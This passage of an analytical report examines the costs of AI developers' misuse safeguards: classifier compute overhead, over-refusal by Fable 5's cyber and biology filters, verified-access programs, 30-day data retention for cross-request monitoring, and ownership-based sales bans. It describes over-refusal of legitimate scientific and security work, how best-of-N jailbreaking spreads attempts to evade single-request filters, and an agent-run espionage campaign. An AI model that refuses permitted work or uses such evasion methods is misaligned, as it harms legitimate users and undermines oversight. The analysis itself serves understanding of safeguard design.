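The 3.5% is also easy to misread, because it is a percentage of the older safeguard's overhead, not of the model's computing. If the older safeguard added 23.7% to the model's computing, then 3.5% of that is about 0.8%, which is close to the "roughly 1%" in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. The 0.8% is only a rough estimate, because the older system in this comparison used a smaller output classifier than the system measured at 23.7%.

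Anthropic calculated the 1% overhead for traffic on Claude Opus 4.0, a large and expensive model. The second-stage classifier costs the same to run whichever model it monitors, so the overhead could approach 5% on a model that costs a fifth as much to run. The trial ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is cheaper than Opus, but Anthropic gave no percentage for that model.

In the table, refusals fall by about a third between the oldest system and the newest, and rise slightly when the probe replaces the small language model. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the two rates measure different things. The 0.38% was the increase in refused conversations under a filter for chemical weapons, while the 0.05% is the share of all queries refused by a filter with a wider scope.

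Still, 0.05% is one query in 2,000. The researchers measured it over December 2025 in a shadow deployment, which normally means that a system scores live traffic without acting on the results. The figure includes any dangerous requests that deserved refusal, so the rate of wrongful refusals was lower. The average is a poor guide to how often scientists would be refused, though. In earlier tests the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, and customers in biology and cybersecurity have complained about refusals.

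If a developer spends $10 billion a year on serving customers and screens all of its traffic, a classifier with an overhead of 23.7% costs $2.37 billion a year, which makes it one of the company's larger expenses. With an overhead of 1%, the classifier costs $100 million a year, and a dispute about whether to run it would probably be about refusals rather than cost.

### Independent measurements

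These figures all come from Anthropic, but outside researchers have measured simpler filters on ordinary hardware. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) timed several classifiers and priced them at Amazon's cloud rates. The cheapest, which counts words and runs on an ordinary processor, took 3.4 milliseconds per request and cost $0.17 per million requests, although their formula gives $0.19. The most expensive, a small language model called Gemma-2B, took 48.5 milliseconds and cost $13.54.

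Some errors make these estimates too high, and others make them too low. The researchers sent requests one at a time, which wastes much of a chip's capacity and makes each request seem more expensive than it would be in a busy data center. A large developer would also pay less than Amazon's list price. But the researchers timed the language models on an A100, a powerful data-center chip, and then calculated the cost using the hourly rate of a smaller machine.

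The low-compute filters were nearly as accurate as Gemma-2B on familiar kinds of attack but did much worse on unfamiliar ones. When the researchers tested a cascade on collections of attacks it had not been trained on, the word-counting stage classified 72% of the attacks as harmless with high confidence. A better second stage caught only 397 of those 2,307 misses, since most never reached it. Saving compute on each request is of little use if the first stage misses this many attacks. Anthropic is willing to trust a probe with the first screening because the probe draws on everything the large model has computed.

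In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) measured delays of 50 to 90 milliseconds for separate classifiers with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and about 4 milliseconds for a probe that shared the main model's computation. The two sets of timings come from different graphics cards, the probed models were very small, and every prompt was clean, single-turn English. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of harmless prompts, the probe caught 80% of harmful ones, compared with 93% and 99.6% for the two best separate classifiers.

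Users may never notice even the longer delay. A small separate classifier can read the prompt at the same time as the main model, so it need not postpone the first word of the answer (Cunningham et al., 2025). A cascade adds a wait only for the few requests that go to the second stage.

Classifiers that reason before deciding are slower. One example is OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which anyone can download. OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, lists *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* at $0.07 per million input tokens, with response times of 0.17 to 0.36 seconds. OpenAI cautions in *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* that the model can take a lot of time and computing power.

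These costs can be expressed as a share of what a customer pays, assuming the main model is priced as Sonnet was, at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. A million exchanges of the average length in Anthropic's sample would then cost the customer about $67,000. A short request is a better comparison for Majhi and colleagues' results, because they trained one of their classifiers on no more than 512 tokens at a time. A million requests, each with 500 input tokens and 200 output tokens, would cost $4,500.

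| Classifier | Cost per million requests | Price of those requests | Share of the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Haiku-based pair (early 2025) | $15,900 | $67,000 | 24% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, input only | $1,400 | $67,000 | 2% |
| Gemma-2B | $13.54 | $4,500 | 0.3% |
| Word counting | $0.17 | $4,500 | 0.004% |

The first two rows use the prices customers pay, which include a profit, and the last two use the cost of renting a machine. The gap between the two pairs therefore overstates the difference in computing. The shares would be higher for a developer that sells a cheaper main model.

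### What rivals deployed

OpenAI was running comparable safeguards well before the computing cost fell. It launched its o3 and o4-mini models in April 2025, and CADE's *OpenAI deploys new safeguards for AI models to curb biothreat risks* describes a monitor on them that looks for prompts about chemical and biological threats. In July it released ChatGPT Agent and treated it as highly capable in biology and chemistry, meaning it might help a novice cause severe harm. Semafor covered the warning in *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025). OpenAI's announcement, quoted in *GPT Agent Is Standing By*, listed "always-on classifiers and reasoning monitors" among the safeguards. GPT-5, released later that summer, also has a cascade, in which a fast classifier picks out content about biology and a slower model reviews it.

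OpenAI has disclosed one figure for this overhead. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, published in October 2025, reports that safety reasoning had taken as much as 16% of total compute in some recent launches. If the total includes both the main model and the safety work, safety reasoning added 19% (16 / 84) to the main model's compute. This is the top of a range, and OpenAI also uses the same system to check images and video, so the figure for biology alone may be much lower. Still, 19% is close to Anthropic's 23.7%, and OpenAI had this overhead months before Anthropic published the 1% version.

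OpenAI probably shouldn't count as having copied Anthropic, though. Its monitor for o3 appeared about three months after Anthropic's first paper and a month before Anthropic turned on its classifiers for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The two companies seem to have built similar defences at the same time because each company's safety policy required them as its models improved. OpenAI's monitor is therefore poor evidence about what makes practices spread, but good evidence that an overhead of around 20% did not deter a large developer. OpenAI has since extended its safeguards to cybersecurity. According to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the model, released in March, was OpenAI's first general-purpose model with protections for high capability in that area.

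Google DeepMind fits the hypothesis better. In January 2026, Kramár, Engels and colleagues reported in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that their research had informed the use of probes in public versions of Gemini. They cited Anthropic's work on probes and gave cost as a main reason for choosing them, since monitoring every exchange with a comparably capable model could double the expense. Their best cascade outperformed a classifier based on Gemini 2.5 Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. Because the probe costs almost nothing, the formula implies that the cascade passed on about 2% of requests.

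Google's researchers still had to design new kinds of probe, because probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones and training on long prompts raised the training cost more than tenfold. The new probes target cyberattacks, whereas Anthropic's papers concern weapons of mass destruction. Google adopted the method after it became cheap but applied it to a different danger, so this is at most a partial case of adoption. The company already had other protections against misuse in 2025, before its researchers described the probes.

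In 2023, more than a year before Anthropic's paper, Meta released Llama Guard, a classifier that other companies can run alongside their own models. Meta therefore can't have adopted classifiers from Anthropic. Majhi and colleagues also list Prompt Guard, a Meta model small enough to run on ordinary processors, and LlamaFirewall, which combines several checks. Publishing a filter costs far less than running one on every request, and someone who downloads Meta's openly available models can leave the filter out.

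None of these papers or announcements describes what xAI runs, so its position on classifiers is best treated as unknown.

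## Legitimate customers turned away by cyber and biology filters

Now that the computing cost of misuse classifiers is down to about 1%, their main drawback is that they frustrate legitimate customers. A filter Anthropic tested in December 2025 refused only 0.05% of queries. In June 2026 the company put far stricter filters on a new model, and it loosened them by September after customers complained.

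### Why a tiny refusal rate can lose customers

A developer that handles 100 million exchanges a day and blocks 0.05% of them blocks 50,000. If one exchange in 100,000 is real misuse, there are only 1,000 misuses a day, so even a filter that catches all of them also blocks 49,000 harmless exchanges.

Wrongful blocks also cluster. If half of them fall on the 1% of traffic that comes from security and biology users, the refusal rate for that group is:

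24,500 wrongful blocks / 1,000,000 exchanges ≈ 2.5%

The filters wrongly refuse about 2.5% of requests from biologists and about 0.025% from users outside the filtered fields, such as lawyers. At 40 requests a day, a biologist gets a wrongful refusal about once a day and a lawyer about once every hundred days.

At two cents an exchange, all the specialists in the example bring in only $20,000 a day. But a company may choose one supplier for its whole staff. If a bank that spends $10 million a year, or about $27,000 a day, switches because its security team is fed up with the filters, the developer loses more revenue than if all the specialists had left.

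Longer tasks are also more likely to be blocked at some point. If each request has a 0.05% chance of a block, a session of 100 requests has a 4.9% chance of at least one (1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰), and an automated job of 1,000 steps has a 39% chance. Because real blocks cluster, most jobs would be blocked less often than these figures suggest, and a few much more often.

### What Fable 5 blocked

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names. Fable 5 went on general sale with filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. Mythos 5 had some of those filters off and went only to vetted organizations. Anthropic's apps sent flagged requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, a step called a fallback. In its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic said that fewer than 5% of sessions had a fallback and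 warned that the filters would catch some harmless requests.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the company deliberately launched the model with a filter that blocked almost all biology queries. Anthropic had concluded that Fable could significantly help someone make a weapon, and that a narrower filter would have taken weeks or months longer to build.

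Complaints followed within days. Valentina Palmiotti, a security researcher at IBM X-Force, said Fable rejected anything loosely related to security, including a request to read a blog post, according to *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026). The immunologist Derya Unutmaz complained that it flagged the word "cancer", according to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*. In comments to Fortune (2026), Anthropic apologized for another filter, which targeted work on building frontier AI models, and agreed to make it visible to users.

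An independent test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, put 120 multiple-choice exam questions to Fable 5 through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The filters blocked 43 of them, while Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

| Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
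| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

With only fifteen questions per subject, the true rate for high-school biology could be as low as about 80%. The zero for computer security does not contradict Palmiotti, because exam questions about security concepts are very different from real code.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models reports much lower refusal rates. On harmless questions about sensitive subjects, Fable 5 refused 0.01% through the API and 0.49% on Claude.ai, against 0.35% and 0.49% for Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 refused 0.03% through the API. But the questions cover 16 areas of Anthropic's usage policy, such as violence, so these rates are weak evidence of how often the models refuse requests about laboratory work or penetration testing (attacks on a company's systems by people it hires to test them). Anthropic also tested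 Fable with model-switching on, so a question that was switched to Opus and answered probably did not count as a refusal.

The same document shows that the filters, not the underlying model, were turning defenders away. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 a set of 61 coding requests that were harmless or had both defensive and offensive uses, and ran each ten times with the filters off. The model helped 99.64% of the time, compared with 94.84% for Opus 4.8.

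### How Anthropic loosened the filters

Anthropic tightened its cyber filters before loosening them. Researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities, and on June 12 the US government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model for everyone. Anthropic trained a new classifier before the model returned on July 1. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless coding and debugging.

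In a list of what the filters were meant to stop, Anthropic acknowledged that they blocked a large fraction of low-risk work, such as scanning public systems or finding vulnerabilities that other models could already find. It blocked this work deliberately, as a "safety margin" around the dangerous requests.

On August 7 Anthropic deployed a new biology filter, after rewriting the rules with expert advice and retraining the classifier. It reported that in testing the new filter reduced biology fallbacks, in which a request is sent to a weaker model, by about 85%. Students and doctors benefited most. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research.

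Fable 5.1 followed on September 1. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Claude Code users could expect about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session. Part of that drop came from a rule change that let users ask the model to find vulnerabilities, though not to write exploits (code that uses a vulnerability to break in), so the 60% overstates how much more accurate the filter became. Requests for penetration testing or for scanning compiled programs still went to Opus. In the earlier example, a 60% cut would take the specialists' refusal rate from 2.5% to 1%. A specialist who sends 40 requests a day would still be refused once every two or three days.

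### The remedies and their costs

A fallback to a weaker model is better than a refusal, but users lose the stronger model where it would have helped most. When given known Firefox crashes to work from, Mythos 5 wrote a working exploit in 88.4% of trials and Opus 4.8 did so in 8.8%. The fallback therefore withholds a dangerous ability from attackers, but also from the people a company pays to test its defenses. The loss is smaller in ordinary coding. On the benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1, the same model with fewer filters, scored 60.9%.

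API customers get no fallback unless they ask for one or build their own. The developer Heloir Yan points out in *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the API returns a refusal as a successful response, so software that checks only for errors can miss it.

Verified access lets professionals past some of the filters once the developer has checked their identity. *Know Your Scientist* (2026) proposed this for biology in February, following banks' practice of confirming a customer's identity and then watching for suspicious behavior. Anthropic already had a free program for security workers using its Opus and Sonnet models, and aimed to decide on applications within two business days. Its *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* warned that the company would sometimes decline eligible people by mistake, and that approved users might still be blocked. Customers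 who bought Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex could not join.

In October Anthropic extended the program to Mythos and split it into three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out.

| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Target for a decision | Maximum users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Malware analysis, incident response | Two days | No default limit |
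| Red Team Access | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Two weeks, but running late | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Attacking power grids or payment systems with permission | None | 25 |

Individuals can apply only for Defense Access, so a freelance penetration tester can't get the tier meant for penetration testing. They also need government identification and may have to take a live selfie. Companies that want Red Team Access have to run background checks on staff and control the devices they use, and a security firm needs separate approval for each service it sells. The checks serve a purpose because attackers have reason to steal verified accounts. But Anthropic has to pay people to review the applications, and high demand has already slowed the reviews.

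Biologists waited longer for access. By September 1, nearly three months after Fable's launch, Anthropic had enrolled only the first participants in its life-sciences program. By November, life scientists could apply for access to the latest version, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

From August 21, Anthropic also let business customers have Mythos 5 scan their own code and return a list of vulnerabilities with suggested patches. Customers could not put their own questions to the model, so the tool did not help defenders with any other task. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) also announced $35 million in credits for securing open-source software. That is about 0.04% of Anthropic's annualized revenue, and credits cost the company less than their face value.

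### Did customers leave?

The evidence that customers switched supplier over refusals is only anecdotal. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, said users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the filters (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). Perla gave no numbers, and routing companies benefit when customers use several suppliers.

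Anthropic's sales don't show whether the filters drove customers away, because the filters were only one of several possible reasons that growth slowed in the third quarter. Anthropic loosened the filters quickly, which suggests that it feared losing business, but it also had better classifiers by then and may have loosened the filters anyway.

### OpenAI and Google

A developer loses fewer customers over its filters when its main rival has them too, and a customer who left Anthropic for OpenAI might have met similar ones. On the day Anthropic released Fable 5.1, OpenAI announced that its upcoming Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cyber ability and that it would at first give the strongest of those abilities only to trusted testers. OpenAI also warned that Astra's safeguards could slow or stop legitimate work, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers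 ahead of IPOs*.

For biology, OpenAI runs a special access program for selected institutions that have service agreements with it, and concedes that its standard safeguards cause some researchers "high friction". The program's description refers to the July 2025 safety document for ChatGPT Agent as recent, so OpenAI probably had the idea before Anthropic opened its own life-sciences program and shouldn't count as having copied it.

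Google uses probes against cyberattacks on Gemini, and it joined Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft in drafting a scale for how serious a jailbreak is. The scale doesn't help a biologist whose question Gemini refuses, and it is unclear how often that happens or whether Google offers verified professionals a way around its filters.

### Were the strict filters worth it?

The case for the filters depends on what Anthropic would have done without them. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic would not have released the model unfiltered, so a customer who fell back to Opus 5% of the time should compare that with using Opus all the time. A rough calculation supports this argument. Fable 5 was available for about 65 days before its successor arrived, so if 5% of sessions lost the whole benefit of the new model, the average customer lost as much as from a delay of about three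 days (65 × 5%). Anthropic thought the alternative was a delay of weeks or months.

The filters also made misuse much harder. Anthropic built an automated attacker that tried to get models to complete simple hacking tasks. It succeeded on 57% of the tasks with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5. The UK AI Security Institute got answers to single dangerous questions within hours, but it could not reliably carry out a long attack in its first few days of testing.

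The case against these filters is strongest in cybersecurity. When Anthropic examined Amazon's report, it found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. Blocking that work on Fable did little to stop attackers, who could use another model, but it meant refusals for defenders who used only Anthropic's products. Anthropic argued in July that finding and disclosing vulnerabilities helps defenders more than attackers, and in September it allowed the practice on a more capable model. The earlier block may have given its vetted partners more time to patch their software, but nobody has shown how much this helped.

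The biology filters are easier to defend, even though blocking high-school questions made nobody safer. Biologists whose questions fell back to Opus were no worse off than if Anthropic had held Fable back, and the harm Anthropic feared was far greater. How much biologists lost depends on whether Anthropic could have had a more precise filter ready in June. Producing one took about two months after the launch, so Anthropic would have had to start earlier, and in the month before launch it was already moving staff from other teams to double the number working on cyber safeguards.

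## Keeping customer data for misuse monitoring

In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring companies that used Fable 5 to let their prompts and answers be kept for 30 days. Some companies refused, and OpenAI offered them an alternative. Twelve weeks later, in September, Anthropic announced a replacement for the rule and also loosened the model's filters. This is the nearest thing to a natural experiment on what a safety practice costs, but Anthropic changed so much else at the same time that we can't work out the rule's cost from its sales.

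### Misuse spread over many requests

Most misuse classifiers judge one exchange at a time, so an attacker can get around them by spreading an attack across many exchanges. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request. If each version has a 0.5% chance of working, 300 versions have a 78% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.995³⁰⁰). A filter with no memory blocks each failed attempt without connecting it to the others, while a monitor that can compare requests can detect hundreds of near-copies from one account, a pattern unlikely to come from innocent use.

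Spying and extortion campaigns are harder to spot because each step can look like routine computer work. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, describes an operation against roughly 50 organizations in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. Criminals also steal the logins of legitimate customers, so their requests come from, say, a bank's own account, and only a change in how that account is used reveals the theft.

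To compare requests across days and accounts, someone has to store them.

### Why some customers want nothing kept

Zero data retention is a contract term under which the developer keeps no copy of a customer's prompts or the model's answers after processing them. Most customers don't have it. OpenAI keeps logs of API traffic for up to 30 days by default and exempts only customers it approves. Anthropic already kept conversations from consumers and from companies using its standard chat product. The June rule therefore removed an exemption that mattered mainly to large and regulated companies.

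These companies have good reasons for wanting it. Strict rules limit who may read privileged legal material, drug-safety reports or a bank's non-public information, and an AI company's staff are not among those allowed. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, a business that lets a new supplier hold its data may also have to notify all of its own customers and update their contracts.

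Storing customer data exposes it to theft and court orders. In the *New York Times* copyright case, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, OpenAI said the order did not affect its zero-retention customers because it had never kept their data. Some executives also fear that AI companies will learn their trade secrets from the logs, although OpenAI and Anthropic say they don't train on business customers' data without permission.

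### From the June rule to the November replacement

The rule took effect on June 9, the day Anthropic launched Fable 5, and covered every platform that sold the model. It overrode existing zero-retention agreements, as Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned. Anthropic promised to delete the data after 30 days unless its systems had flagged it or the law required keeping it. A small group of approved reviewers could read flagged conversations, and a tamper-proof log recorded each time they did. On Amazon's and Google's clouds, the data stayed with the cloud provider.

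A company that refused the rule would lose only Fable, because it could still use Anthropic's older models with zero retention. Companies could also turn retention on for one workspace and leave it off in others.

Microsoft, which sells Claude through its own cloud, told its employees the day after the launch not to use Fable for work, according to Mentat's *Zero, with an asterisk* (2026). The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests models on questions it keeps secret, declined to run its verified tests on Fable. In *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026), a consultant who advises companies on AI described an "almost allergic reaction" among them. The consultant spoke anonymously because the firm works closely with Anthropic. That relationship makes the criticism a little more believable, but the quote isn't evidence of how many customers stayed away.

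Few companies had time to decide in June, because the US export order took Fable offline from June 12 to July 1. The retention rule was still in force when Fable returned, and Jetstream Security's *AI Advisory* (2026) repeated its warning to users in medicine, finance and law. In an August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that the rule would be unpopular with customers used to zero retention and could hurt its business if rivals did not adopt a similar one.

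OpenAI instead reaffirmed zero data retention for approved customers on August 19, in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). The post noted that "some recent frontier-model deployments" had required customers to give it up. It also previewed Private Safety Processing, a system for finding patterns of misuse across requests without letting OpenAI's staff read the requests. Bloomberg reported the next day that Anthropic planned to soften its own rule.

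Anthropic confirmed this on September 1, when it announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). The system was not ready, so Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable with zero retention in the meantime. EFS entered public beta in late November, as *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on November 23. For almost twelve weeks, some of Anthropic's largest customers could use Fable without the monitoring that Anthropic had considered necessary in June, although the filters on single requests still applied to them.

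The 30-day rule remains the default. Anthropic's *Covered Models* extends it to Fable 5.2, which the company designated on November 9. *Covered Models* also describes the zero-retention arrangement as temporary and meant for customers' internal use.

### Who pays for the replacement

Under EFS, a customer can store its prompts and answers in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Automated systems scan a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberweapons or the use of stolen credentials. When they find a suspicious pattern, they create a "Safety Case" for the customer's security team. Anthropic runs the monitoring for customers who buy from it directly, Amazon runs it for Bedrock customers, and Google runs it for customers of its own Claude service.

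| | June rule | EFS with customer storage | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the logs are | With Anthropic or the cloud provider | In the customer's cloud account | In the customer's storage, or encrypted on OpenAI's servers |
| Who can read flagged conversations | Approved Anthropic reviewers | The customer | The customer |
| Who receives the alerts | Anthropic | The customer | The customer in full; OpenAI gets the category and severity |

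Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but the customer pays its cloud provider to store, read, write and transfer the data, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out. That bill should be small next to the cost of using the model. In Anthropic's 2025 sample, an average exchange was about 20,000 tokens, or roughly 80 kilobytes of text, so a million exchanges fill 80 gigabytes. At a typical price of 2.3 cents per gigabyte, storing them for a month costs less than $2. Even if the other charges came to ten times as much, the total would be about $20. Running the same million exchanges would cost about $224,000 at Fable 5's launch prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens.

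Reviewing the alerts costs far more. Suppose a bank's employees and agents run 200,000 sessions a day and the monitor flags one in 10,000. The bank gets 20 cases a day. At half an hour each, they take 70 hours a week, enough work for two analysts. If each analyst costs $200,000 a year, the bank pays $400,000 a year for work that Anthropic's reviewers would have done under the June rule. The cases contain no prompts or answers, so the analysts also have to find the conversations in the bank's own logs.

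Part of the cost has therefore moved from the developer to the customer. Anthropic paid to design the system, with advice from more than 100 customers, and still pays to run much of it, but it needs fewer reviewers and should lose fewer sales. Many customers seem to prefer the arrangement anyway. Wells Fargo praised keeping the logs itself while Anthropic runs the detection. A large bank already employs people to watch for misuse by insiders, but a small law firm with no security team may find the review work a bigger burden than the original rule.

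### Did the rule slow Anthropic's sales?

Mowshowitz says Anthropic discusses Fable's data retention problem on page 49 of its S-1, though a mention in a filing doesn't show that the problem was large. Nolan and *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (EconoTimes, 2026) both reported the amended filing's third-quarter results without mentioning retention.

The slowdown looks smaller in dollars than in percentages.

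| 2026 | Revenue | Growth | Increase in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | $4.7 billion | | |
| April–June | $11.6 billion | 144% | $6.8 billion |
| July–September | $17.0 billion | 47% | $5.4 billion |

If Anthropic's revenue had grown by as many dollars in the third quarter as in the second, it would have been $1.4 billion higher. Price cuts and discounts account for about $0.6 billion of that. The retention rule and all other causes together account for the remaining $0.8 billion, about 5% of the quarter's revenue.

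The loss can also be estimated from the customers' side:

lost revenue = quarter's revenue × share from zero-retention customers × extra they would have spent × share of the quarter affected

The rule applied in full from July 1 to August 31, or 67% of the quarter. The other inputs are guesses, because Anthropic hasn't published them.

| Share of revenue from zero-retention customers | Extra spending if they had used Fable | Lost revenue |
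|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | $60 million |
| 20% | 20% | $460 million |
| 40% | 30% | $1.4 billion |

The formula counts only extra spending because these customers could stay on older Claude models. If some left altogether, Anthropic lost more than the formula estimates. The top estimate is still hard to believe, since it would account for the whole $1.4 billion shortfall and mean that price cuts caused none of it.

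Other causes were also at work, though some fit the timing better than others. According to Mowshowitz, customers disliked Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, which would have hurt sales even to companies that had no objection to data retention. Axios reported corporate resistance to AI spending on June 2, a week before the rule. OpenAI's Astra is a weaker explanation for July and August, because on September 1 OpenAI was still promising to release it soon. Mowshowitz also mentions claims that summer hurts demand, but these are nearly impossible to check for a company whose revenue grew twelvefold in a year.

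Sales growth apparently didn't pick up after Anthropic relaxed the rule, as it should have if the rule had been the main obstacle. Annualized revenue at the end of October was 19% above the third-quarter average. That is growth of about 9% a month over the roughly two months from the middle of the quarter to October, compared with about 14% a month between the second quarter and the third. But companies can take months to approve a new model, and on September 1 Anthropic also loosened its filters and launched Fable 5.1, which it estimated would cost 25% less than Fable 5 for typical work. The price cut alone could hide a modest recovery in sales to banks.

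OpenAI's business revenue more than doubled in under three months, but that doesn't settle the question either. The growth could have come from companies switching because of data retention or from companies preferring its models.

The rule probably reduced Anthropic's third-quarter sales, perhaps by a few hundred million dollars, without being the main reason for the slowdown. The loss in profit was smaller because Anthropic was buying extra computing capacity at high short-term prices that quarter, and had to buy less of it when customers stayed away. A better estimate would need separate figures for zero-retention customers, which only Anthropic and its cloud partners have.

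### A refusal to match, then a similar design

OpenAI did not adopt the June rule. It already kept 30-day logs for ordinary customers, which cost it little in sales, but it declined to remove the exemption for the customers who cared most about data retention. That fits the hypothesis that rivals pass over costly practices. OpenAI also had a reason to refuse besides cost, because it could win customers from Anthropic by offering the exemption Anthropic had withdrawn.

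Yet the two companies ended up with nearly the same replacement. OpenAI's safeguards for zero-retention customers used to judge each interaction separately, but its new system looks for patterns across interactions, as EFS does. Neither company seems to have copied the other. OpenAI announced its system 13 days before Anthropic did, but Anthropic could hardly have spoken to the more than 100 customers it consulted in that time, and Bloomberg knew of Anthropic's plan within a day of OpenAI's post.

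Anthropic's rule may still have pushed OpenAI toward monitoring these customers. OpenAI published its plan ten weeks after the rule took effect, and Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted it with Anthropic's policy. But OpenAI gave its own reasons for wanting the system, including the risk that an agent keeps acting after someone tells it to stop, and might have built one anyway. The outcome is best described as OpenAI refusing to match an expensive practice, then moving toward a cheaper one with the same purpose.

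OpenAI's terms also let it keep more customer data than its August post suggests. It can withdraw zero retention from particular customers on particular models after written notice. It can then store their data in encrypted logs that its staff may not read unless the law requires it. If it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, it can instead keep conversations that its classifiers flag and have people review them. This is close to Anthropic's June rule, except that OpenAI would apply it to one customer at a time.

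The cheaper design, which sends alerts to the customer, may also catch less misuse. It works well when a thief has stolen the customer's login or one of the customer's agents has run out of control, because the customer is the victim and wants to know, but it works badly when the customer is the attacker. OpenAI at least learns the type and severity of the activity and can cut the customer off. Anthropic offers EFS only to eligible organizations, which makes a criminal front company less likely to get it but does nothing about a dishonest employee on the team that receives the alerts.

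## Refusing Chinese-owned customers and unsupported regions

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to businesses that Chinese companies control, even when those businesses operate outside China. It has estimated the lost revenue at hundreds of millions of dollars. OpenAI and Google confirmed in July 2026 that they had been supplying such businesses.

### Why Anthropic looks at ownership

A developer that restricts sales by location can check a customer's internet address, phone number and payment details. These checks don't show who owns the customer. A Chinese technology company's subsidiary in Singapore has a Singapore address and bank account, so it passes these checks.

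Anthropic had already barred companies based in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, as RTÉ reported, but some were getting access through subsidiaries abroad. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to any organization controlled, through its ownership, from a country where Anthropic doesn't sell. That includes any business more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those countries.

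If a company in Shenzhen owns all of a Singapore holding company that owns 60% of a German robot maker, the robot maker passes a location check but fails the ownership test. A 40% stake would fall below the 50% threshold, but Anthropic could still refuse the robot maker if the Shenzhen company controlled it another way, such as by choosing most of its board. As worded, the rule also covers Riot Games, a video game company in Los Angeles, because Tencent owns it.

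An ownership rule is harder to enforce than a location rule because owners change and some countries keep company registers private. Anthropic's rule also covers indirect access, according to The Decoder. When Anthropic sells through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, it presumably depends on those companies to identify the buyers.

Anthropic's main reason was that Chinese law can force companies to share data or help the intelligence services wherever they operate, so a subsidiary's work with Claude could end up serving the Chinese military. It also feared distillation, in which a company trains its own model on another model's answers.

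### How much revenue Anthropic gave up

An Anthropic executive told the *Financial Times* that the effect on revenue would be in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", TRT World reported. *Anthropic to Stop Selling AI Services to China-Owned Groups* (Hughes, 2025) reports that the company expected some of that business to go to rivals.

The chief executive later gave a figure that sounds higher. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* on February 26 that Anthropic had forgone "several hundred million dollars in revenue". He published this during the dispute over military use of Claude, when he had good reason to stress what the company had sacrificed for national security. Neither figure has a stated time period. Amodei also described the customers as firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, but the rule covers every company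 with a majority Chinese owner.

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.382 billion, or about $5.5 billion a year at that rate. If the executive meant $100 million to $300 million a year, Anthropic gave up sales equal to 1.8% to 5.4% of its annualized revenue.

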